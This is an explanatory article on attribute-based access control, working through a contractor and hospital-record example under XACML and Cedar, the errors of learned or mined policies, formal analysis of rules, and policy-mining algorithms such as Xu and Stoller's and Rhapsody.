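# Attribute-based access control and permissions adjusted by machine learning

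## Access control, attributes and the places where learning enters

Access control is the part of a computer system that decides whether a person, program or AI agent may perform an operation (read, edit, delete) on a resource (a file, a database, a network service). It follows authentication, a separate step that establishes who the requester is, for example by checking a password or fingerprint. In attribute-based access control (ABAC), the system decides each request by testing written rules against attributes, which are named facts such as department = cardiology or time = 14:30. Learned models now write some of these rules from logs, remove permissions that look unneeded, score how risky a request is, and in some systems grant or refuse requests directly.

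### Too much access, and too little

The usual aim of access control is least privilege, which means a requester should hold only the permissions its work needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published the principle in 1975. *Access Control and Authorization*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, adds that the requester should lose each permission once it is no longer needed.

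Few organisations give people exactly the permissions they need, mainly because work changes faster than permissions do. Schneier on Security's *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009) describes a business group of 3,000 people that made 1,000 role changes in three months. People who change roles need their new permissions immediately, but removing the old ones isn't urgent. Managers often don't know which permissions a job requires, so they give a new arrival all of a colleague's permissions. Sinclair's *Access Control In and For the Real World* (2013) studied four companies in finance, software and healthcare, with 52 participants, and called current practice "dysfunctional at best".

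Programs can also hold more permissions than they need. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 real applications built from small functions that run on demand in Amazon's cloud. They compared the permissions developers had written down with the calls in the source code, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards greatly raise the average number held, because a single asterisk grants every action a service offers (106 for Amazon's file storage). But applications also had excess permissions without wildcards. In one task-management application, five functions shared a policy of six permissions although each needed only one, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

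Policies that give legitimate users too little access tend to end up giving too much, because administrators have to loosen them when a user is refused, often in a hurry. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many security mistakes to trial and error while fixing such refusals. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, report that 38.1% of the repairs in that study introduced a security misconfiguration. They also found a forum question about a refusal by the Apache web server where the most popular answer was to switch access control off altogether. In their own experiment, 20 participants worked on five real cases, and the share of insecure fixes fell from 44.0% without help to 2.0% with a tool that showed the alternative changes and the access each would allow.

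### One contractor under three models

Suppose a contractor may read the files of one project, called Harbour, during office hours.

An access list is attached to a resource and identifies who may use it. The owner of the Harbour folder can add the contractor's name with the permission "read" in a minute. This settles the contractor's access in advance, and the entry stays until someone remembers to delete it. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, the reference text on the subject from the US standards institute NIST, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe such leftover entries as the way users accumulate privileges. A simple list of names and permissions also cannot limit access to office hours.

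Role-based access control (RBAC) puts a role between people and permissions. An administrator gives the role "Harbour contractor" permission to read Harbour files, then assigns people to the role and removes them when they leave. This is tidier than a list for one project, but a company with 40 projects needs 40 contractor roles. If contractors on site may edit while remote ones may only read, it needs 80, and if the hour of the day matters too, it needs 160. Each further yes-or-no condition can double the number of roles, which practitioners call role explosion.

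Under ABAC an administrator could write the original requirement as a single rule:

```
permit read if
    requester.employment = contractor
    and requester.project = resource.project
    and 08:00 <= time < 18:00
```

The second condition compares an attribute of the requester with an attribute of the resource. It doesn't name any project, so the same rule works for 40 projects or 400. When the contract ends, the personnel office changes one attribute without having to edit the rule.

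An ABAC policy can be longer than this. In *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) point out that *n* yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations, and in the worst case each combination needs its own role under RBAC or its own rule under ABAC. Ten attributes could therefore require 1,024 roles or 1,024 rules. They propose using stable attributes, such as position and office location, to define roles, and putting faster-changing ones, such as time of day, into rules. If four of the ten attributes are stable and six are not, the company needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules. In one version of this design, the rules can only reduce what the role allows, so the requester receives only the permissions that both the role and the rules allow.

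That overlap preserves an advantage of RBAC, which lets an auditor see directly the most that a given employee could ever access. Under pure ABAC, the auditor may have to run a large set of rules in the same order as the live system, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that this can make an employee's risk exposure impossible to determine.

### What makes an attribute trustworthy

The contractor rule is reliable only if the attribute values it tests are correct. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) note in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* that a wrong value produces the same wrong access whether it came from complacency, error, delay or malice. If the personnel office forgets to record that a contract has ended, the former contractor can keep reading files even though no component has malfunctioned.

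Requester attributes describe whoever is asking for access, including their employer, job, clearance and current project. Different offices supply these attributes. Typically, the personnel office provides names and the security office provides clearances. Requesters must not be able to change their own attributes. Hu and colleagues assign the lowest level of confidence to self-reported values and the highest to values from an original source. A clearance that someone typed into a web form might therefore be enough for access to public information, but it should not give access to a sensitive system.

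Resource attributes describe the requested resource, such as its owner, project or sensitivity. The owner usually sets them when creating the resource, often for business reasons that have little to do with security. A file saved in the wrong folder may carry the wrong project label for years. Here too, the danger is that a requester may be able to edit the values. An organisation can guard against this by cryptographically binding the labels to the file, so that any later change can be detected.

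Environment attributes describe the circumstances of a request, such as the date, the time, the location, the state of the system or the current threat level. The system has to detect them at the moment of the request because nobody assigns them in advance. How far they can be trusted therefore depends on how the system measures them. For example, a location reported by the requester's own device is much easier to fake than the time on the company's server.

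Some attribute values are calculated with a formula. The 2019 guide uses the example of a credit score, and treats whether the score came from the credit agency and whether it is right as separate questions. An organisation can be certain of the source and still dispute the score. The same is true of a risk score, a number or level that estimates how likely a request or account is to be hostile. Encryption and signatures can prove which model produced the risk score, but they don't make it accurate.

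### Four places for a learned model

*Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the research up to early 2022 and found no machine learning in the field before 2006. It sorted the work by task, from extracting and testing policies to monitoring them and making decisions. Sorting the work by where the model's output enters the system helps show who gains or loses access.

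Learning can enter as early as the writing of the rules. Policy mining derives rules automatically from existing permissions or access logs, but those rules can allow too much access or too little. If every contractor in the log happened to work by day, a rule with no office-hours condition fits the log but also lets contractors in at midnight. If the log contains no year-end audit, the auditor may get no rule. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) treats mined rules as approximations for this reason.

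Language models can also write rules from a description, though *RAISE* (2026) reports that even frontier models have difficulty producing a correct policy in one attempt. The paper describes training a nine-billion-parameter model to write rules in Cedar, a policy language, and checking each draft against the most access it may grant and the least it must grant. The trained model beat untuned frontier models on scenarios held out from training. Producing valid syntax was easier than passing the check. For about a third of the inputs sampled during reinforcement learning, every policy the model produced failed the check.

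A model can instead pick out permissions that people already hold but that look unused. If it can only remove permissions, its typical mistake is to take away one that somebody needs once a year. This can still widen access indirectly, because when that person complains, an administrator fixes the problem by trial and error and may grant more than the model took away.

When a model supplies a risk score, the written rules still determine access. A rule might refuse any request that scores above 80 and require a step-up check, such as touching a security key, above 50. ABAC needs no new mechanism for this, since the 2014 NIST guide already included threat level among the environment conditions. Whether the score widens or narrows access depends on the rule that uses it. If the rule adds the score as an extra condition to pass, the score can only narrow access. But some organisations may want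 to save people effort by waiving a check when the score is low, and then a hostile request with a falsely low score gets in more easily than it would without the model.

The last possibility is that the model itself decides whether to grant access, after training on past requests or existing permissions. It can then wrongly grant or wrongly deny any request, and many kinds of model have no readable rule to inspect. A common safeguard is a short list of hand-written prohibitions that override the model when it would grant forbidden access.

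The safeguard is meant to prevent excess access, but it can also block access the policy grants. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured this on five public policies, without logs from any running system. One of the researchers and three language models each turned the policies' prose into prohibitions. Between 50% and 70% of the clauses that transcribed an explicit "only X may do this" blocked something the policy grants. This happened because the sentence usually governed only one section, while the policy allows a request if any of its rules allows it. Without a check against the full policy, the four sets of prohibitions would have withheld between 16% and 78% of all the access the policies grant.

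### Counting the two errors

A false grant is access that the system allows but should have refused. A false refusal is access that the system refuses but should have allowed. We also count a needless step-up check as a false refusal, because it inconveniences the requester even if the request eventually succeeds. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 requests.

| | System grants | System refuses | Total |
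|---|---|---|---|
| Should go through | 80 | 20 (false refusals) | 100 |
| Should not go through | 10 (false grants) | 890 | 900 |

The false refusal rate is 20 out of the 100 rightful requests, or 20%. The false grant rate is 10 out of the 900 wrongful ones, or about 1.1%. Precision is the share of grants that were right, 80/90 or 0.89. Recall is the share of rightful requests that the system granted, 80/100 or 0.80, which equals one minus the false refusal rate. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80), or about 0.84. Research on detecting attacks usually counts an attack as the positive case, so low precision there means many false alarms, which is normal when attacks are rare.

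Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 0.97 here, but it is the least informative of these numbers because a system that refused all 1,000 requests would still score 0.90.

More and Sural (2025) encountered this problem with language models in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*. They generated artificial tables of permissions, in which about 10% of the entries were grants, and asked models to recover the underlying rules. On a table of 5,000 entries, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason step by step, reached an accuracy of 0.89, about the same as refusing everyone would have achieved. Its recall was 0.15, so its rules denied most of the access that should have been granted. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem on 4,000 entries, with recall of 0.85 and precision of 0.23, meaning that more than three quarters of the access it granted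 was wrong. The results varied considerably from one table size to the next and concern 2025 models on synthetic data, so they are more informative about the measures than about what current models can do.

F1 catches both of these failures, but it counts a false grant and a false refusal as equally bad. In the invented table, refusing everyone would remove 10 false grants and add 80 false refusals. If one false grant does more than eight times the harm of one false refusal, refusing everyone would do less total harm, even though such a system is useless in practice. The comparison depends on the ratio between the two harms, which the standard scores leave out. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati argue for reporting the two errors separately, and their own results are a good reason to. They compared mined rules with a learned model on a real document-management policy. Under four of the five rule-selection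 methods they tried, the rules did better than the model on one error and worse on the other.

Shen and colleagues observe that users report refusals but rarely notice or complain about excess permissions, which tend to surface only after an attacker has used them. An organisation that judges its system by complaints will therefore hear very little about false grants. A false refusal usually harms the requester first, who loses an hour or a day's work, while a false grant mostly harms the owner of the data or the people it describes. In a hospital, both errors can harm the same patient, whose doctor can't open the record in an emergency or whose neighbour on the staff can open it out of curiosity.

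## How a rule engine decides a request for a hospital record

At a fictional hospital, a cardiologist on night duty asks at 02:10 to read a patient's record from a ward computer. The hospital's system follows the NIST guide by Hu and colleagues and XACML, a standard language for access rules. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), published by the industry standards body OASIS, defines the language and the components that evaluate its rules.

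The hospital has three rules about reading records. Clinicians on shift may read the records of their own department. Nobody outside the care team may read a sealed record, which might belong to a colleague or a celebrity. In an emergency any clinician may read a record after stating a reason, and the hospital logs the access. Written as logical conditions, the rules look like this:

```
shift rule:      permit read if
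                     requester.profession = clinician
                     and requester.on_shift = true
                     and requester.department = resource.department

seal rule:       deny read if
                     resource.sealed = true
                     and requester.id not in resource.care_team

emergency rule:  permit read if
                     requester.profession = clinician
                     and request.emergency_reason is not empty
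                 obligation: write the access to the log
```

An obligation is XACML's term for something the system has to do along with carrying out the decision.

### The path of the request

The cardiologist's click sends a request to the enforcement point, which in this hospital is part of the records application. The enforcement point has her login name, the record number and the operation, but no rules and no information about shifts or departments. It passes the request to the context handler, which rewrites it in XACML's standard form and sends it to the decision point.

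Administrators write the rules in a separate tool, the policy administration point, which supplies them to the decision point in advance. The hospital can therefore change the seal rule once for the ward computers, the pharmacy and the doctors' phones, even though each has its own enforcement point.

To evaluate the rules, the decision point needs attribute values that weren't in the request. It gets them through the context handler, which fetches them from policy information points, XACML's name for any source of attribute values.

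| Attribute | Value at 02:10 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| requester.profession | clinician | personnel database |
| requester.department | cardiology | personnel database |
| requester.on_shift | true | ward rota |
| resource.department | cardiology | records system |
| resource.sealed | false | records system |
| resource.care_team | a list of staff numbers | records system |
| request.emergency_reason | empty | typed at the ward computer |

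The rota system works out on_shift from the clock. If the hospital put the hours into the rule instead, a comparison like the contractor's 08:00 <= time < 18:00 would fail for a shift from 20:00 to 08:00, because 02:10 is not later than 20:00. XACML's time-in-range function handles such shifts by treating the end of the range as falling on the next day when necessary. The rule would also depend on whose clock it used, because the context handler must use the time the records application sends with its request and supplies its own only if the application sends none. An application whose clock ran an hour slow would then keep staff out for the first hour of their shift and let them in for an hour after it ended.

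With the values in the table, all three parts of the shift rule's condition are true, so the rule returns "permit". The record isn't sealed, so the seal rule's condition is false regardless of who is on the care team. The emergency rule's condition is false because the cardiologist stated no reason. The decision point returns "permit", the context handler translates the answer back, and the enforcement point opens the record.

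At 08:00 the on_shift value in the rota changes to false, and the rule engine then decides the same request differently. Administrators can also write such rules without knowing who will need access, which Hu and colleagues describe as one of the main benefits of ABAC. For example, a locum who starts work at 20:00 can open the department's records as soon as the personnel office has registered her and she is on the rota.

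### Four results, and two ways to combine them

When a rule's condition is true, the rule returns its effect, "permit" or "deny". When the condition is false, it returns "not applicable", so a false condition in the seal rule doesn't permit the request, and one in the emergency rule doesn't deny it. If the decision point can't evaluate a rule because of an error or a missing value, the result is "indeterminate". Combining the rules' results gives one of the same four results. A draft successor to XACML, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps all four and adds a format in JSON, a common data notation, alongside the original XML.

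A rule engine returns "not applicable" rather than "deny" when no rule covers a request. In one of OASIS's examples, a medical company's only rule admits anyone with a company email address. Bart Simpson requests his medical record from an outside address, so the result is "not applicable".

The enforcement point has to turn these four results into two outcomes. The hospital's is deny-biased, so it opens the record only on "permit". A permit-biased enforcement point refuses only on "deny" and would therefore let Bart in. The standard also defines a base version but leaves its behaviour undefined for any result other than "permit" or "deny", so two products could both conform and treat Bart differently. Under the standard's security notes, an enforcement point must refuse access without an explicit permit, which conflicts with the permit-biased version. Many web servers treat "not applicable"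 as permission. OASIS warns that this is dangerous because the same web address can be spelled in several ways, and an unusual spelling may not match the rule that should refuse it.

If the record is sealed and the cardiologist is not on the care team, the shift rule permits the request and the seal rule denies it. The result then depends on which combining algorithm the administrators have chosen. Deny-overrides denies the request if any rule denies it, and permit-overrides permits the request if any rule permits it.

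| Situation | Shift rule | Seal rule | Emergency rule | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record not sealed | permit | not applicable | not applicable | permit | permit |
| Sealed, no reason stated | permit | deny | not applicable | deny | permit |
| Sealed, reason stated | permit | deny | permit | deny | permit |

Neither algorithm does what the hospital wants. Under deny-overrides, the emergency rule can never give an outsider access to a sealed record, even if the record belongs to the patient who collapses at 02:10. The seal rule has no effect under permit-overrides, because it refuses only people whom no other rule would let in.

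The hospital can solve this by combining the rules in two stages. XACML lets administrators group rules into policies and policies into policy sets, each with its own combining algorithm. The hospital can put the shift rule and the seal rule into one policy under deny-overrides, put the emergency rule into a second policy, and join the two under permit-overrides. If the cardiologist states no reason, the first policy denies the request, the second is not applicable, and she can't open the sealed record. If she states a reason, the second policy permits the request and overrides the first policy's denial, so she can open it.

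This arrangement can still lose log entries. Suppose she types an emergency reason for an unsealed record in her own department. Both policies permit the request, but permit-overrides stops at the first "permit", and the decision point may evaluate the policies in any order. If it starts with the ordinary policy, it skips the emergency policy and doesn't return that policy's obligation to log. OASIS notes that the set of obligations is not deterministic in this case, and offers an ordered version of the algorithm that evaluates policies in the order they are listed. If the emergency policy is listed first, every valid emergency request produces an obligation to log.

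An enforcement point may grant access only if it understands the attached obligations and can carry them out. Because logging is an obligation, it must refuse the emergency request if the log server is down at 02:10. The hospital could downgrade logging to advice, which XACML allows an enforcement point to ignore, but then some emergency access might go unrecorded. With a temporary log inside the records application, the hospital could grant emergency access and still record it while the server is down.

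### A missing attribute and an old one

Suppose the rota system is down and on_shift has no value. The result depends on MustBePresent, a setting that administrators choose wherever a rule refers to an attribute. If it is false, which is the default, the missing attribute counts as an empty collection of values. No value equals true, so the shift rule is not applicable. If the setting is true, the missing value is an error and the rule is indeterminate.

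The cardiologist can't open the record in either case, since no other rule permits it and the enforcement point is deny-biased. But the error is more useful to her than the silent failure, because the decision point can report which attribute was missing, and the enforcement point can obtain a value and resend the request. The standard allows a decision point to withhold this information for security reasons, in which case she gets an unexplained refusal.

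A missing value is more dangerous in a deny rule, such as the seal rule, than in a permit rule, because the default setting then leads to a grant instead of a refusal. If the hospital imported some records from an older system that had no sealed attribute, the seal rule is not applicable to them, the shift rule permits the request, and the cardiologist can read a record that ought to be sealed.

If the hospital sets MustBePresent to true for the sealed attribute, the seal rule is indeterminate instead. XACML records what a failed rule could have returned, which for the seal rule is "deny". Under deny-overrides, a "permit" can't override a possible "deny", so the whole ordinary policy is indeterminate and the enforcement point refuses the request. Permit-overrides would return "permit" despite the failure.

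OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules where possible. Its example is a policy that grants access unless the requester is a credit risk. If the decision point has no information about the requester's credit, it may grant access wrongly. The information may be missing because a server is down or because the requester has used privacy controls to hide it.

An attribute's value can also be out of date. Suppose the cardiologist moved from general medicine to cardiology yesterday, but the decision point's copy of the personnel data won't be updated until 03:00. At 02:10 the copy still lists her department as general medicine. That doesn't match the record's department, so the shift rule is not applicable and the system wrongly refuses her. Until the update, she can also still open unsealed records in general medicine, although she no longer works there.

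The decision point reports no error when an attribute value is out of date, as with the contractor whose departure nobody recorded. XACML rules can require a value to come from a particular issuer, and the decision point must use the same values throughout one evaluation, but neither measure shows how old a value is.

If the hospital fetched every value from its original source at the moment of the request, the ward would have to stop working whenever the personnel database was down. Local copies are faster and remain available during such failures, but their values are older. Hu and colleagues list attribute caching among the things to consider when putting a system into service.

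At 02:10 the cardiologist will probably get around the problem by typing an emergency reason. The log will then show an emergency when the actual cause was a late database update. If this happens often, reviewers will have a harder time finding the people who used the emergency rule out of curiosity.

### The same rules in Cedar

Amazon's policy language Cedar has fewer options. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe an engine with only two answers, allow and deny, and one way of combining rules. It allows a request if at least one permit rule is true and no forbid rule is true, and denies everything else. This resembles XACML's deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point. The shift rule and the seal rule look like this in Cedar, where the principal is the requester and the context holds facts about the request:

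```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when {
    principal.profession == "clinician" &&
    principal.onShift &&
    principal.department == resource.department
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.sealed && !(principal in resource.careTeam) }
unless { context has emergencyReason };
```

The hospital used XACML's two stages to make the emergency rule override the seal rule. It can't do that here because forbid always overrides permit, so it has to write the exception into the seal rule itself, in the last line. Another permit rule (not shown) admits clinicians who state a reason.

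Cedar's documentation distinguishes an implicit deny, when no permit rule is true, from an explicit deny, when a forbid rule is true. An administrator dealing with a complaint can resolve an implicit deny by adding a permit rule, but no number of permit rules will override an explicit deny.

The hospital's application would have to write the log itself, using the information Cedar returns. Along with the decision, Cedar returns the determining policies, which are the rules that produced it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains that in its hosted Cedar service, Verified Permissions, all true permit rules are determining policies if no forbid rule is true. The application can therefore log every request for which the emergency rule is on the list, regardless of the order in which the engine evaluated the rules.

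According to Cedar's security documentation, the engine ignores any policy that produces an error. Because Cedar refuses by default, a missing attribute leads to a refusal when it affects a permit rule, but not when it affects a forbid rule. If a record has no sealed attribute, the forbid rule produces an error and the engine ignores it. The shift rule is still true, so the cardiologist can read the record. The Cedar source code for version 4.11.0 contains no other way of handling errors, although the developers debated some, according to a comment in the code.

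One Cloud Please, a site about cloud computing, describes a similar case. A forbid rule is supposed to block connections to an administrative endpoint unless viaAdminNetwork is true. For calls from outside the administrators' network, the application leaves this value out instead of setting it to false. The rule therefore fails for the calls it should block, and Cedar allows them.

The response from AWS's service includes a list of errors, so a cautious application could refuse access whenever that list isn't empty. But then one badly written rule could deny people access to records they are entitled to read, and in a hospital that may be the worse failure.

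It is better to catch the problem before the rule goes live. Administrators can write a schema, which lists the attributes of each kind of requester and resource and marks some as optional. Cedar's validator then flags any rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. In the documentation's example of the correct form, the rule makes the check and then reads the value. For the seal rule this would be:

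```
resource has sealed && resource.sealed
```

This passes validation, but it doesn't protect the records. If the attribute is missing, the expression is false, the forbid rule doesn't apply, and the cardiologist still gets in. The only change is that Cedar no longer reports an error. To be safe, the rule has to treat a record of unknown status as sealed:

```
if resource has sealed then resource.sealed else true
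```

### What analysis can prove about the rules

A reviewer could easily miss the difference between those two versions. Cedar's analysis tool can find it, because it compares two sets of rules over all possible requests. It translates both sets into a logical formula that is true for any request one set allows and the other denies. A program called an SMT solver then searches for values that make the formula true, or proves that there are none. For the two seal rules, it would find a request by an on-shift cardiologist outside the care team for a record without a sealed attribute.

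The same method can prove that a rule set never allows something. Write Z for "the record is sealed", T for "the requester is on the care team" and E for "the requester stated an emergency reason". The hospital wants to know whether anyone outside the care team can read a sealed record without stating a reason, so the solver looks for a request that satisfies

```
allowed and Z and not T and not E
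```

Cedar allows a request only if no forbid rule is true, so "allowed" implies

```
not (Z and not T and not E)
```

The two lines contradict each other, so no such request exists. The proof doesn't depend on the permit rules, so it still holds if more are added. Unlike a test against last year's log, it also covers staff the hospital hasn't hired yet. But it assumes that every record has a value for the "sealed" attribute.

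Cutler and colleagues show how the analysis can also uncover a request that is wrongly refused. In the rules of a small to-do list application, they merged a ban on interns creating lists into a more general rule. The solver found an intern who could no longer see which lists he owned. Adding a condition that limited the ban to creating lists fixed the mistake. Across the paper's example applications, the tool took 75.1 milliseconds on average to translate and answer a question.

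The solver can give exact answers because Cedar is a restricted language. For example, it has no general loops. Cutler and colleagues argue that the more a policy language can express, the harder its rules are to analyse. The method works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the rules, so it also applies to drafts like those in *RAISE*.

The researchers also used the proof assistant Lean to prove some properties of the language. They proved that the engine always refuses a request when a forbid rule is true, and never allows one unless a permit rule is true. To save time, the engine evaluates only the rules that could apply to a given requester and resource, and the team proved that this shortcut never leaves out a rule that matters. They also proved that validated rules don't cause certain errors, as long as the data fit the schema. Work on the proofs exposed several bugs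 in the design. The engine that customers run is a separate program, written in Rust. The team compares it with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs, which provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

None of these methods checks whether the attribute values are correct. The proof about sealed records would hold even if half the records had the wrong value for the "sealed" attribute.

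### Upkeep, and the list of who can reach a record

The hospital's rules fit on half a page, and most of the work is keeping the attributes they use correct. Hu and colleagues note that a large organisation also needs ways to develop and distribute rules, share requesters' attributes between its parts, and manage the attributes of its resources.

An accurate value can still cause a wrong decision if the rule uses a different word for the same thing. OASIS gives the example of an engineering department where everyone except secretaries may change the source code. The department merges with another, whose secretaries are called administrative assistants. All the records are correct, but the assistants can now change the code. Reusing a username can cause a similar problem. Cedar's documentation describes a rule that gives access to a user called "alice". If Alice leaves and a new employee is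 given the same username, the new employee also gets any access that old rules still grant to it. The documentation recommends permanent identifiers that are never reused, and the hospital's care team lists need the same precaution.

ABAC makes access hard to list for patients as well as auditors. If a patient asks who can read a record, the hospital has to evaluate the rules for every member of staff. *ABAC Lab* (Bui, Mauvais and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this. Its test data show that a short policy can grant a lot of access: 25 rules for a document distribution service produce 32,961 permissions for 500 users and 300 resources. The rules come from a case study of a real company's requirements, but a program generated the users and resources, because organisations are generally unwilling to share such data.

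Bui and colleagues left time conditions out of these policies. The hospital's shift rule changes the list of readers at every shift change, so a patient asking who can read the record would have to specify a time. The emergency rule lets any clinician open the record at any hour by typing a reason, so even for a single time, a complete list of possible readers includes every clinician in the hospital. The patient has to rely on the log to find out which of them have used the emergency rule to read it.

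## Learning readable rules from access logs

The hospital's administrators wrote their three rules by hand. But an organisation that wants to replace thousands of old access lists may have nobody who knows what the rules should be. Policy mining is meant for such cases. *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies* (Xu and Stoller, 2013) presented the first policy mining algorithm for ABAC.

They define the input as a list of granted permissions, each consisting of a requester, a resource and an operation, together with the attribute values of all requesters and resources. The output is a set of rules that grants exactly the permissions on the list, names individual people or files only where attributes are not enough, and is as simple as possible. Without the last two requirements, writing one rule per permission would trivially solve the problem, but the rules would be as hard to manage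 as the list.

Rules are harder to learn from a log because it contains only the permissions people used, which may be a small part of those they hold. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) therefore lets the rules grant some access that isn't in the log and leave out some that is.

### Six accesses and two rules

Suppose two hospital wards, cardiology and geriatrics, each keep a handover file. Each ward has three nurses and a clerk. One month's log contains six accesses:

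| Requester | Profession | Requester's ward | Operation | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | nurse | cardiology | read | cardiology handover |
| Ben | nurse | cardiology | read | cardiology handover |
| Chloe | nurse | cardiology | read | cardiology handover |
| Eve | nurse | geriatrics | read | geriatrics handover |
| Finn | nurse | geriatrics | read | geriatrics handover |
| Gus | nurse | geriatrics | read | geriatrics handover |

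The clerks, Dan in cardiology and Hana in geriatrics, don't appear in it.

Xu and Stoller's algorithm starts from a single access, say Ana's. It looks for attributes that have the same value for Ana and for the file, and finds the ward. Then it collects everyone who has the same permission and the same match, which gives Ana, Ben and Chloe, and writes a rule that describes them:

```
permit read if
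    requester.profession = nurse
    and requester.ward = cardiology
    and resource.ward = cardiology
```

The next step is to generalise. The algorithm replaces the two fixed values with the relationship between them:

```
narrow rule:  permit read if
                  requester.profession = nurse
                  and requester.ward = resource.ward
```

This rule also covers the three accesses in geriatrics. In a larger log, the algorithm would pick another uncovered access and start again, until every access was covered. It would then merge rules that contain the same relationships by pooling their values, so rules for nurses and doctors might become one rule for both. Finally, it would simplify the rules by trying to remove conditions, and select those that cover the most permissions for their length.

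Xu and Stoller measure length as a weighted sum of the number of values, relationships and operations in each rule, with weights set by the user. With all weights at 1, the narrow rule scores 3 (one value, one relationship, one operation). Six rules that each name one person, one file and one operation would score 18. Finding the policy with the lowest score is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large input. Xu and Stoller's algorithm uses heuristics and may miss the shortest policy.

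In the simplification step, the algorithm might try to remove the condition about nurses:

```
broad rule:   permit read if
                  requester.ward = resource.ward
```

The broad rule scores 2 and also reproduces all six accesses, but it lets Dan and Hana read the files too. The 2013 algorithm, which starts from a complete list of permissions, would reject it for granting something that isn't on the list. The version for logs compares the two rules using a score, where lower is better:

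```
score = length
        + a × (permissions granted but not in the log) / (number of requesters)
        + b × (share of log entries that the rules would refuse)
```

The narrow rule scores 3. The broad rule scores 2 + a × 2/8, so it wins if *a* is below 4 and loses if *a* is above 4. The user chooses *a*, and nothing in the log indicates what it should be. The same six entries could come from a hospital where the clerks are supposed to archive the handover notes at the end of the year, or from one where they should not open the file at all.

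A rule that permits more than the log shows is sometimes correct. In one of Xu and Stoller's examples, a lecturer adds and reads scores in a course's gradebook, and a student assistant adds a score. From these three log entries, the algorithm produces a rule that also lets the assistant read scores. The original policy did allow this, although the log has no entry of the assistant doing it.

A user can also settle the matter beforehand by marking attributes that the algorithm must not drop. If the hospital marks profession, it gets the narrow rule. For their 2013 tests, Xu and Stoller knew of no suitable public policies from real organisations, so they wrote three, for a university, a health care provider and a project management office, with 9 to 11 rules each. They generated the permissions that these rules grant and tried to recover the rules from them. The algorithm came close, and it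 recovered all three policies exactly when they marked the type of resource as an attribute to keep.

### Sparse logs

Those tests used complete lists of permissions, but real logs are much less complete. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018) introduced an algorithm called Rhapsody for such logs in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*. Cotrini Jimenez's doctoral thesis, *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (2019), describes the algorithm in full and defines a log as sparse if it contains less than 10% of all possible requests. Three real logs easily met this definition. One, which Amazon released for a prediction contest, covers more than 12,000 users and 7,000 permissions, and fewer than 7% of the users had ever requested any given permission. More than 95% of the requests in the three logs had been granted, because people mostly ask for what they know they can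 have. Refusals, which could have settled the question about the clerks, are therefore rare.

Many earlier algorithms score a rule by its confidence, the share of the possible requests it covers that the log shows as granted. The broad rule covers eight possible requests (each member of staff and their own ward's file), and six of them are in the log, so its confidence is 0.75. This fairly high figure is an average of 1 for the nurses and 0 for the clerks.

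Rhapsody uses a stricter measure, reliability, which is the lowest confidence found among the rule and every narrower version of it that covers at least *T* possible requests. If *T* is 2, these include the version that covers only the clerks, so the broad rule has a reliability of 0, while the narrow rule has a reliability of 1.

The thesis has a larger example with 48 members of staff and a single permission. The rule "all French staff" has a confidence of 0.75 and the rule "all engineers" has 0.67, so the usual measures rank the first higher, even though no French technician has ever asked for access. The reliability is 0 for the French staff rule and 0.5 for the engineers rule. One of the older algorithms would output the rule for French staff even if the log showed that every French technician had been refused.

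Rhapsody first lists every rule that covers at least *T* possible requests. It then discards any rule that covers a refused request or has a reliability below a second threshold, *K*. Finally, it discards rules for which it has a shorter equivalent. Cotrini Jimenez proves that the output contains exactly the rules that pass these tests. Rhapsody's computing time rises steeply with the number of attributes, though it processed every log in the experiments in less than 24 hours.

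The strictness of the guarantee depends on the two thresholds, *T* and *K*. If *T* were 3 in the ward example, the two clerks would be too small a group to count, and the broad rule's reliability would rise to 0.75. The best values of *K* in the experiments were close to the share of all possible requests that the log shows as granted. With *K* set this way, a rule for a permission that 5% of staff have used can pass if about 5% of each sizeable group has used it. The other 95% then get access because their colleagues used it.

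Cotrini Jimenez also changed how to test such algorithms. The standard method hides part of the log and checks the mined rules against it. Since the hidden part contains no one who never requested access, this method doesn't penalize a rule that would let such people in. The thesis's alternative, universal cross-validation, also tests rules on possible requests outside the log and counts a grant there against the rule's precision. In these tests on the Amazon logs, a log of students entering a computer lab at ETH Zurich, and some synthetic data, Rhapsody granted more than 80% of the hidden rightful requests in most cases, while Xu and Stoller's algorithm had an F1 score of 0 in most cases. Decision trees, which also yield rules, produced policies about ten times as long as Rhapsody's on the contest data.

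These results come from testing rules on held-out requests from real logs, not from using the rules in service. The rate of false grants was close to zero, but it was measured on refused requests, and the logs contain few of them. The scoring also favours refusal. In the example with 48 staff, American secretaries are entitled to the permission but none has asked for it, so Rhapsody leaves them out, and the new test would penalise an algorithm that let them in. Cotrini Jimenez defends this by arguing that false grants are harder to detect and more dangerous, while people who rarely ask will give administrators few refusals to correct.

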